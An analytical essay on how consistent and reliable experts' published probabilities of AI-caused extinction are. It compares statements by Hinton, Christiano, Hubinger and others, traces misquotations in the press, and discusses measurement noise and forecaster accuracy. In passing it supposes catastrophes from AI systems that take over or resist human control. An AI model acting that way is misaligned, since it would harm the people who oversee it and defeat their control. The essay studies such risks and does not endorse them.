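| November 2026 | Channel 4 News | "A significant chance" | AI exterminating humanity, no date |

Transcripts of recordings support the first and third rows. The others are weaker evidence because they come from quotations and summaries in the press. The vaguest is the 10% from 2023, which comes from *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. According to that article, Hinton raised the figure a year later. Moving from 10% to the middle of the 10–20% range changes the log-odds by about 0.5, which is less than the day-to-day noise in Ruth's invented panel. The first figure also covered catastrophic consequences in general. The tester can record a small unexplained shift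 here, but should be wary of calling it an update.

Several of the other estimates differ because they answer different questions. Fortune reports that Hinton told CBS there was a 10–20% chance of AI taking over and called the figure a "wild guess". A takeover could leave people alive, so that range doesn't have to match his range for extinction, although the two are identical. In another interview, summarized in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he put the chance of catastrophic outcomes within 20 years at 20%. He could give a lower figure for extinction over the same period without contradicting himself.

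The BBC answer also fits the range Hinton usually gives. If he puts extinction within ten years at 10%, and extinction in the coming decades at 10–20%, then at least half of the risk falls in the first decade. This is consistent with his telling the BBC that his time horizon had shrunk. He used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026). So the log should record that he announced a change in timing but not in the total.

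The April 2024 row looks most like a contradiction. About 38 minutes into the recording, Hinton said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. He added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He then gave 10–20% as a plausible figure that takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows.

Readers who see only half of that answer will misunderstand Hinton's position. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the part about 50% without the part about other people's opinions, while some news articles give only 10–20%. The two numbers differ by 1.4 to 2.2 in log-odds, so the choice between them matters about as much as the choice between the XPT's AI experts and its superforecasters. The full answer contains no contradiction, because Hinton explained why he had two numbers.

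### An independent number and an adjusted one

Both numbers can be sincere if they answer different questions. A doctor might look at a scan and think it probably shows a tumor, then learn that three equally experienced colleagues think it probably doesn't. She can honestly say 60% when asked how the scan looks to her and 25% when the patient asks how likely a tumor is, because the second answer also accounts for her colleagues' opinions as evidence. She would mislead people only if she gave one number as the answer to the other question.

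Hinton's two figures imply that he gives other people's views a lot of weight. If his own estimate is exactly 50% and he averages percentages to get 15%, his own view can have at most 30% of the weight, even if everyone else said 0%. Averaging log-odds requires less deference, since his 50% and a typical colleague's 3%, weighted equally, give 15%. Nothing he said shows which method he used, if any.

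A tester should therefore ask for both the independent and the adjusted estimates and label them. Each set has to be coherent on its own, but the tester shouldn't compare an independent estimate of extinction with an adjusted estimate of AI takeover. The two kinds of estimate should also change for different reasons. If many of Hinton's colleagues become more worried, his adjusted estimate ought to rise even if he learns nothing new about AI, while his independent one can stay the same. His 2026 statements don't include an independent estimate, so nobody can tell from them whether it is still above 50%.

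The distinction also matters when somebody averages a panel's estimates. Suppose three researchers have independent estimates of 50%, 5% and 1%. After talking, each adopts the group's average in log-odds, which is 7.5%, and gives that figure to journalists. Readers may take the agreement as strong confirmation, although the researchers' own reasoning produced very different estimates. Hinton's CBS answer raises the same problem, because he said he agreed with Musk. A list that shows 10–20% next to both names may not contain two separate judgments.

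Hinton has also given numbers for a practical purpose. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would tell them there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. In October 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the 10–20% figure "not grounded on science", Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific. In Constantin (2026), *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, he compares the risk to a 10% chance of a bus crashing, which would be enough to keep you off the bus. In the longer quotation in 凤凰网, he adds that the number is meant to show that the risk is serious, and that nobody knows how serious.

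Hinton told the BBC that it would be silly to say the chance was only 1%, so he seems to mean more by his number than general alarm. A tester could find out how much more by asking whether he would also call 3% or 40% silly. If he meant only general alarm, 10% and 20% would be nearly interchangeable, and a coherence test would require more precision than he ever offered.

### Christiano's separate numbers

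Paul Christiano, the former head of alignment at OpenAI, published a list of probabilities in 2023. He had quoted a few numbers on a podcast and seen people misinterpret them, so he separated the questions he thought they were mixing up. "Powerful AI" in the table means AI that makes human labor obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability, 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
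| Those systems or their AI successors take over | 22% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, for any reason | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The numbers fit together. The 22% consists of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for later ones. The 20% consists of 11% for deaths from a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive wars. The 22%, the 9% and a further 15% for other ways of ruining the future add up to 46%.

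Christiano published estimates of 46% and 11% on the same day, in the same post, for different events. If one list of p(doom) estimates gives his as 46% and another gives it as 11%, a reader could easily conclude that he changed his mind or contradicts himself, since the gap is 1.9 in log-odds. One commenter on the post, whose own p(doom) was 80–90%, had thought that Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%. Christiano's estimate for the event the commenter had in mind was 46%, so the two disagreed less than the commenter had believed.

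In the discussion under the post, Christiano also guessed that systems built by humans would have about a 50% chance of taking over if nobody made any effort to prevent it, and that eventual takeover would be perhaps 80–90% likely if that neglect continued indefinitely. He doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption. Someone compiling a list of estimates could attribute almost any level of worry to him by leaving out the condition.

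Christiano also warned readers about occasion noise. He wrote that he gives different numbers on different days, sometimes because of new evidence but normally because the numbers are imprecise. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Those three answers, which he meant only as an illustration, have a standard deviation of 0.69 in log-odds. If his answers really vary that much, a fall from 46% to 33% between two interviews would be no reason to think he had become less worried.

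His latest odds date from September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI nonprofit. A footnote in the original text, Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gives numbers for the "meaningful risk" that Chivers reported. He estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and adds that he doesn't claim to have a model that produces "precise or stable estimates".

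| Date | Christiano's statement | Event, horizon and conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 15% | Takeover by AI systems that humans build, no calendar date |
| September 2026 | 4% and 15% | Loss of control within one year and within three years, all things considered |
| November 2026 | 1 in 3 | AI able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down |

Christiano gave a figure of 15% in both 2023 and 2026, but the first had no end date and the second covers only three years. A list that recorded only percentages would hide this difference. If his total for any AI takeover were still 22%, about two-thirds of it would now fall before September 2029. He also wrote that he "now" believes in this near-term danger because of AI's recent progress and the continued difficulty of alignment. So the question changed and, by his own account, his view did too. We don't know by how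 much his view changed, because he gave no three-year figure in 2023.

The two figures from September also imply a third. If nobody has lost control of AI by September 2027, and he has learned nothing else by then, under the fourth rule his probability of a loss of control in the following two years must be 11% / 96%, or about 11.5%. A tester can ask him then for his estimate and what else he has learned.

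The November figure comes from Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. It is the probability that a certain kind of AI exists, so reporting it as a one-in-three chance of doom would be a mistake. If it and the 4% covered the same year under the same assumptions, and humanity could lose control only to AI that powerful, the chance of losing control given such AI would be 12%. Yet Christiano said in his September statement that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment.

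Several things could reconcile these views. Christiano's 1 in 3 is conditional on nobody slowing down, while his 4% includes cases where companies or governments do. Better alignment methods may arrive in time, and a loss of control might come only after the year is over. He may also have changed his estimate in the two months between the statements. The tester should class the figures as answers to different questions and ask him for the chance of losing control within the year if such AI arrives, which would connect them.

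### How a decade became four years

Evan Hubinger's post of 8 September 2026 is easy to check because it is short and public. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* correctly gives the horizon as the next ten years. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's words exactly but then describes them as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030".

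A decade from the post ends in September 2036, while even the end of 2030 is only 4.3 years away. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over the decade would mean about 4.4% by the end of 2030, and a 10% risk by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the decade. The slip therefore roughly doubles the risk that Hubinger's lower bound implies. Someone who logged both versions as separate statements would also wrongly conclude that Hubinger had changed his views.

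The article may have confused "the next decade" with "this decade". Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's post, had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone before this decade ends. The article doesn't explain the date, and a tester only needs to correct it.

Other reports from September 2026 and earlier contain similar slips:

- 凤凰网's September article credits Coxon with the estimate above 10%, so a log based on it would put Hubinger's number under the wrong name.
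- Briefly's *Shut It Down* calls Hubinger a former Anthropic researcher, although he still worked there.
- The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) says that Hinton told the BBC the chance was over 10%, then quotes him calling "a 10% chance" not unreasonable.
- The summary at the top of Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity* gives his estimate as 20%, while the article below gives 10–20%.

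Scribner accurately wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade, but that phrase leaves out nearly all the information in ">10%". It also fits the estimate of the XPT's superforecasters, who put the chance of extinction by AI before 2030 at 0.0001%.

The errors in these five articles are small, and in three of the articles a careful reader could spot the problem by comparing the text with the quotation or figure beside it. The errors become serious when someone builds a record from headlines and summaries alone. That record could list Hinton's estimate as 20%, then 10–20%, then over 10%, and a researcher might try to explain two apparent changes of mind that came from editing.

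### Musk, Amodei and Bengio

The records of three other prominent people have more gaps.

| Person | Date | Statement | Event and horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | Unknown; Axios repeated it in September 2026 | As high as 20% | Extinction, no date |
| Elon Musk | Unknown; in Shendruk's list of September 2026 | 10–30% | Extinction, no date |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things going really badly, no date |
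| Dario Amodei | Unknown; in Shendruk's list of September 2026 | 10–25% | Extinction, no date |
| Dario Amodei | November 2026 | A warning about AI and bioweapons, without odds | Misuse of AI, no date |
| Yoshua Bengio | 13 October 2026 | A signature on an open letter, without odds | Failures to contain AI models |

The top of Musk's range is 20% in one source and 30% in the other. He may have given the two figures on different occasions, or someone may have miscopied one. Without his original words, the tester can't classify the difference and should leave it open rather than count it as evidence that Musk is inconsistent.

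Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly, which could happen without everyone dying. Shendruk, however, defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction and lists Amodei's as 10–25%. If his numbers were always about the broader outcome, his probability of extinction could be much lower than the list suggests. A reader who compared his 25% with Hubinger's figure for the death of all humans would also be comparing different events.

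Axios gave no newer odds for Amodei or Musk in September 2026. Their most recent statements are about what to do. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) describes Amodei repeating his warning about bioweapons in November, and links to a report that Musk had backed Amodei's call to slow AI down. Neither statement can be recorded as a probability. Someone could support slowing down because they put the risk at 50%, or because they put it at 1% and think that is far too high.

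The same is true of Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers. In October, he and Hinton joined about 400 other scientists in signing a letter that calls for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Signing it shows concern but doesn't state a probability, so the column for Bengio's odds in 2026 stays blank.

### A revision in writing

Joe Carlsmith's record is much easier to read. In his 2021 report, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022, he added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. Both figures refer to the same event and date, and he stated the change himself, so it is clearly an update rather than a misquotation.

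Carlsmith's increase from 5% to "above 10%" is at least 0.75 in log-odds. This doesn't indicate overreaction, because a coherent person who starts at 5% has up to a 50% chance of reaching 10% at some point. But his note doesn't give an upper limit or identify which of his six premises had become more likely. A reader can therefore confirm that he updated but can't check whether the evidence justified the size of the update.

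A clear record doesn't make an estimate more accurate. Carlsmith could keep the question fixed because he was editing his own document, while Hinton was mostly answering interviewers who chose the wording. Hinton's record could be just as clear if interviewers read him his previous answer, with its date and definition, and asked what had changed.

### Shading a number for an audience

People may also give a number they don't believe because of who is listening. The best evidence is a first-person admission. Hinton, for example, said he didn't say "more than 50%" because others thought the risk was lower, though he linked this to a reason for giving their opinions some weight. A skeptic in FRI's 2023 study called their own earlier answers deliberately cautious. Neither case shows how common the practice is.

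Pressure can also act before someone has formed an estimate. Gowers admits to having partly resisted thinking about extinction by AI for fear of what the answer would require. Someone who came to believe there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years might have to make a big effort to reduce it, or be unable to look a young grandchild in the face. Gowers compares this to never having read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. If other people avoid the subject for similar reasons, surveys will miss some of them and record others' answers before they have thought about it much.

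Claims about what other people privately believe are weaker evidence. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words in the press to sound reasonable, but express fear in private. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the online discussion of Carlsmith's report, made a similar complaint about organizations. In 2017, the careers advice group 80,000 Hours had put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI at 1% to 10%. The commenter, drawing on private correspondence with researchers, said that more than 80% of specialists in the field put it above 10%, and worried that readers remember only the lowest number in a range. Both accounts may be right, but outsiders can't check private conversations, and neither account shows that any particular person's public figure is too low.

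Some critics suspect AI insiders of understating the risk to seem sensible, while others suspect them of overstating it to seem important. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Shendruk thinks somebody very likely benefits when AI insiders warn of extinction. Hubinger's number is consistent with either suspicion, and with the simpler explanation that he wrote what he believed, so the log doesn't record motives.

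An experiment could measure the effect without accusing anyone. Researchers could ask a panel of AI experts for their estimates, telling a randomly chosen half that their answers would appear under their names and promising the other half anonymity. If the named group's median were 5% and the anonymous group's were 10%, the difference of 0.75 in log-odds would estimate how much publicity lowers the answers. Researchers could also ask everyone for both an independent estimate and one adjusted for colleagues' views, to find out whether the named group was deferring more to colleagues or was just more careful in public.

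## What instability says about the worth of the numbers

Christiano warned that he might say 50% one day and 33% two days later. A reader could conclude that his estimates aren't worth having, or only that a single estimate isn't enough. The right conclusion depends on how the reader wants to use the number, because noise matters much more for some uses than for others.

### The reliability ceiling

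Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people who have read more about AI give higher estimates of the chance of extinction. The random errors in people's answers are unrelated to how much they have read, so they only spread the answers out and make any relationship harder to see.

Reliability measures how much of the spread is real. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, define it as

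reliability = variance of steady views / (variance of steady views + noise variance).

A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. Noise leaves the covariance between answers and reading unchanged, but it increases the standard deviation of the answers. The correlation therefore shrinks by a factor equal to the square root of the reliability:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

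A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the observed one can't exceed √reliability, a limit called the reliability ceiling. If the measure of reading is noisy too, the ceiling is lower still, because it is multiplied by the square root of that measure's reliability. The formula assumes the errors in the two measures are unrelated. A gloomy mood that raised both a person's estimate of extinction and their answer to "How worried are you?" could push the correlation above the ceiling.

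Take an invented group whose steady views have a standard deviation of 2.0 in log-odds and whose answers have noise of 1.0. The reliability is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and the ceiling is 0.89, which would satisfy most survey researchers. Yet a member who says 10% has a 95% noise band from about 1.5% to 44%, because the band extends 1.96 on either side of the answer's log-odds of −2.20. Averaging several answers from each person narrows it:

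| Answers averaged | Remaining noise | Reliability | Ceiling | 95% band around 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.5% to 44% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 4% to 23% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 6% to 15% |

The gain is this large only if the errors on different occasions are independent. If people partly remember their earlier answers, so that the errors on any two occasions have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four answers narrows the band only to 2–34%.

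Strictly, the band is the range of answers to expect from someone whose steady view is 10%. To estimate a person's steady view from a single answer, the tester should also move that answer toward the group's average, because unusually high answers are partly due to chance. If the group's average is 1%, the best guess for someone who says 10% is about 6%.

### Strong disagreement raises reliability

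The group's reliability can be as high as 0.8 despite a band of 1.5% to 44% because its members disagree so much.

*The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality* (Tighe, McManus and colleagues, 2010) demonstrated the effect with a simulated medical exam. When 10,000 candidates took it twice, their two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.90. Only 1,565 passed the first time. When those candidates alone took it a third time, their second and third marks had a correlation of 0.70. The exam was just as precise, with a typical error of about 3 percentage points in both cases. The correlation fell because the candidates who passed were more alike.

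Estimates of extinction by AI are at the other extreme. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the middle half of the XPT's AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%. If the answers followed a bell curve in log-odds, that range implies a standard deviation of about 3.0. With noise of 1.0, the experts' reliability would be 0.89. It would still be 0.54 with noise of 2.0, which would give a person who says 10% a band from 0.2% to 85%.

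Narayanan and Kapoor treat this spread as a sign that the numbers are unreliable, which is fair in the everyday sense of the word. In the technical sense, however, a wider spread increases reliability. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, calls the noise itself absolute reliability and the ratio relative reliability. A retest of AI estimates should report both. The sports-science simulation *How many athletes are enough?* adds that a high coefficient "does not license confidence in absolute precision", and that estimates of precision from fewer than about 20 people are very rough.

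Psychologists have made this mistake with individual scores before. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, and a popular website used it to tell visitors how biased they were. *The individual-level precision of implicit measures* (Cummins and Hussey, 2025) reports that a score of 0.35 on the race test, which the site called moderate bias, had a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.68. That interval runs from no bias to strong bias. The site has since changed its feedback.

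Cummins and Hussey also warn that using a single noise figure means assuming everyone is equally precise. Suppose half of the invented group repeat a memorized estimate every time, while the other half have noise of 1.41. The average noise variance is still 1.0 and the reliability is still 0.8. But an answer of 10% has no band if it comes from a memorizer, and a band from 0.7% to 64% if it comes from anyone else.

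### Unstable, so worthless?

Noise of 1.0 in log-odds makes single answers useless for fine comparisons. Two people's answers would have to differ by about 2.8, as 10% and 0.7% do, for noise alone to be an unlikely explanation.

The same answers can still be used to rank people by how worried they are. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) says that in research on individual differences, reliability means ranking people consistently. If a tester picks two members of the invented group at random and compares one answer from each, the more worried person will have the higher answer about 85% of the time. If the tester compares averages of four answers, that rises to about 92%. Noisy answers can also show how one person ranks risks. Someone whose answers vary around steady estimates of 5% for AI and 0.5% for nuclear war will rate AI higher about 95% of the time, or more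 often if their moods raise and lower both answers together.

A panel's average is even more stable. If each of 25 members' answers has noise of 1.0, the average has noise of only 0.2. Some evidence suggests that combining answers also improves accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast on the XPT's resolved questions was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

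But averaging removes only the errors that differ between people, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most forecasters may share the same biases. They suspect, for example, that people who already worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. A panel like that could produce a very steady average that was far too high, and one whose members all underestimated AI progress could produce a steady average that was too low.

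### Stable, so informative?

Reliability sets a ceiling on how strongly a number can be related to something else, but even a perfectly reliable number may be unrelated to anything of interest. A person's shoe size hardly changes from one week to the next, so its reliability and ceiling are both close to 1, yet it doesn't show how well the person understands AI.

People can repeat a rehearsed position as consistently as a fact they know. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that stating a high p(doom) has become a way for people in the AI safety community to show commitment, which would give them a reason to keep repeating it. They also expect the XPT's published medians to influence later tournaments, especially if those tournaments reward people for predicting each other's forecasts. Estimates could then become steadier and more alike without anyone learning more about AI.

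Movement in a forecast can be a good sign. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, a co-author of the XPT paper who was then working at Metaculus, describes Metaculus's forecast of whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. It stood at 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. A forecast that had stayed at 34% would have been more stable but less accurate. The movement was not suspiciously large either. Counting only those dates and the invasion itself, the squared changes add up to 0.165, which is less than the initial uncertainty of 0.224.

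Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that a repeat of the XPT might produce different numbers, and they count this against the estimates. Hickman replied that it is "a feature, not a bug". Different answers would be an advantage if participants had learned something, but the critics would have a point if the same people's answers changed as much after three uneventful weeks. The XPT didn't include a plain retest, so neither side can show how much of a future change would be noise.

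### Incoherent, so no belief?

Ruth put the chance of extinction at 4% when asked directly, but the chances she gave for individual causes added up to 7%. Both answers could come from a vague belief that the chance is somewhere between 3% and 8%. The direct question may have drawn an answer from the lower part of that range, and the list of causes may have led her toward the upper part. A range like this is still a belief, because it excludes both 0.01% and 50%, so the mismatch alone doesn't show that she has no belief about extinction and made up both numbers.

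Narayanan and Kapoor, who are critical of these estimates, acknowledge in a footnote that a forecaster's true belief tends to be a wide range. Standard scoring rules reward the forecaster for reporting the average of that range, although the middle value may be closer to what people mean by a belief. If Ruth finds 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible, the middle value is 1% but the average is 3.7%, a difference of 1.3 in log-odds. She could report 1% in one survey and 3.7% in the next without changing her mind.

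Vague beliefs can also be accurate. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) scored medical experts' imprecise probabilities for the answers to 24 questions, such as whether a patient had heart failure, across 27 diseases. The experts were very well calibrated, meaning that answers they considered 70% likely were correct about 70% of the time. But doctors see many patients with the same disease, while nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. The study supports the idea that Ruth could have a real belief without an exact number, but it isn't evidence that her range is accurate.

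Vagueness could excuse almost any contradiction, so the tester should check whether it explains this one. The tester can ask Ruth for the lowest and highest figures she considers reasonable, then ask again a few weeks later. Vagueness explains the contradiction well if she says 3% to 8% both times and her single answers stay inside that range, but not if the range moves from 1–3% to 10–20% without any news. A range from 0.01% to 90% might be honest, but it would mean she has hardly any view about the size of the risk.

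### What an estimate can correlate with

The correlation between people's estimates and the actual outcome is undefined, so the ceiling of 0.89 cannot describe how closely the estimates track the truth about AI catastrophe. A correlation requires both quantities to vary across people. By the end of 2100, AI will either have caused human extinction or not, and that outcome will be the same for everyone on the panel.

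When researchers compare people, they can correlate the estimates only with something that differs between those people, such as knowledge of AI, support for a treaty or accuracy on other questions. Researchers can also compare events, by checking whether a person gave higher probabilities to the ones that happened. Extinction could provide at most one event for that comparison.

That leaves proxies, which Karger and colleagues called "elusive" in a 2022 discussion of how to improve judgments of existential risk. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a recent attempt to find some. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, AI forecasters predict AI-caused disasters of different sizes. The smallest would cost a billion pounds or kill a thousand people, and the largest would kill a tenth of humanity. Researchers can observe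 whether the smaller disasters happen and score those forecasts.

The sequence also allows a coherence test, because any event that kills a tenth of humanity also kills at least a thousand people, so the larger loss can't be more likely than the smaller one. The forecasters pass a similar check on causes. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050 below 5%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by then at 8.5%. But using the small losses to judge forecasts of the large ones assumes that the same skill applies to both. That assumption could easily be wrong if small accidents come mostly from careless use, while the largest disaster would come from AI systems that resist human control.

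### How accurate the XPT's forecasters were

The XPT is the best available source on whether accurate forecasters hold different views about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which chance could explain. Both experts and superforecasters were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. Individually, they did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend.

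This parity weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. They argued that anyone who gives the XPT's risk estimates any credit should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found domain experts to be less accurate. In the XPT's short-range results, the experts did about as well overall, and they did better on AI:

| What AI systems achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
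| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results aren't independent, because anyone who expected slow progress in language models would have done badly on all of them. The superforecasters came closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The superforecasters also expected direct air capture to remove about half as much carbon dioxide as the experts expected, and the actual amount was much lower than both forecasts.

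The superforecasters expected less technological change in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. Their low estimates of extinction by AI may partly reflect this general expectation. If so, their success on questions where little changed is weak evidence that they are right about extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute also divided participants into four groups by how accurate their short-range forecasts were, and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

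This may partly be because there are only 38 questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that luck averages out slowly. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, chance can give the difference between their average squared errors a standard deviation of up to 0.1/√N after N questions, or 0.016 after 38. But if one forecaster knew the true probabilities and the other was typically off by 0.1, the expected difference would be only 0.01. It could take around 400 questions for that difference to reach two standard deviations.

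Suppose accuracy on 38 questions has a reliability of 0.3, estimates of extinction have a reliability of 0.8, and the true correlation between them is 0.3. The reliability formula then gives an expected observed correlation of 0.3 × √(0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.15. Among 100 people, a correlation usually has to reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant. The XPT's results therefore give no good reason to prefer either the worried or the unworried forecasters, but they can't rule out a modest link between accuracy and extinction estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to look again when more questions resolve in 2030.

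Even many more questions might not show who is good at estimating very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so this changes only one forecast in a hundred, and only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecasters answer different questions, the better one would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of getting a better logarithmic score, or about a trillion if they are scored by squared error. They conclude that a systematic overestimate of small risks is undetectable.

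Their conclusion is too strong, because the setup makes detection unusually hard. If both people answer the same questions, the luck they share cancels out, and the number of questions needed for the logarithmic score falls to roughly 100,000. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, it falls to about a thousand. That is still far more than the XPT's 38, but it would be possible with enough questions about rare accidents, diseases and natural disasters.

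A coherence test could catch the same habit without waiting for outcomes. Suppose the forecaster who never goes below 1% gives that answer for an event whose true probability is 0.01%. If the tester splits the event into ten separate causes, the forecaster will give each one 1% too, and the causes will add up to 10%. But the test would miss a forecaster who multiplied every small risk by 100, because that forecaster would give each cause 0.1% and the total 1%.

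### Critics and defenders of stating a number

Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that governments shouldn't use estimates of AI extinction risk to justify restricting AI, because those estimates rest on neither a record of similar events nor a well-tested theory. Showing that a person's estimates are coherent and stable doesn't answer this objection, since a person could convert a strong feeling about AI into a consistent set of probabilities and repeat them for years.

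The tests are more useful for finding faults, which requires numbers. Hickman notes that people interpret phrases such as "almost certainly not" very differently, and that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible". Words can also hide one person's instability. Someone who calls extinction "unlikely" in January and again in June seems consistent, even if they meant 5% the first time and 25% the second.

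Numerical estimates can reveal errors that a phrase like "more concerned" would hide, as an example in Hickman's essay shows. She imagines a reader who puts the chance of an AI existential catastrophe at about one in a million, and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, the reader's estimate of catastrophe rises to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent by the fourth rule, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a total risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. This is probably a slip, since Hickman describes the thousandfold increase as tenfold.

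Gold agrees that putting probabilities on uncertain beliefs can help people compare them and update them when new information arrives. But he objects to a researcher at an AI company announcing such a number to the public, because many listeners will assume it is based on data and expertise. Hubinger's "more than 10%" could be a good starting point for a set of linked questions and still give a newspaper reader the wrong idea of how much evidence supports it. Publishing the noise band and the reasons with the number would reduce that problem, although headline writers might leave both out.

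Harford asks what forecasts are for. Some are small talk, and others are bids for attention or reputation. Even an accurate forecast may not help anybody decide what to do. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their total might have been accurate, but they hadn't thought seriously about whether customers would get that power from mainframes or from smaller machines such as laptops and game consoles.

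A single p(doom) has the same weakness. A government that trusted a figure of 10% still wouldn't know whether to spend its money on preventing engineered pandemics or on keeping control of AI systems. Ruth's separate estimates for each cause don't add up to her total, but they would at least give the government a starting point for that decision.
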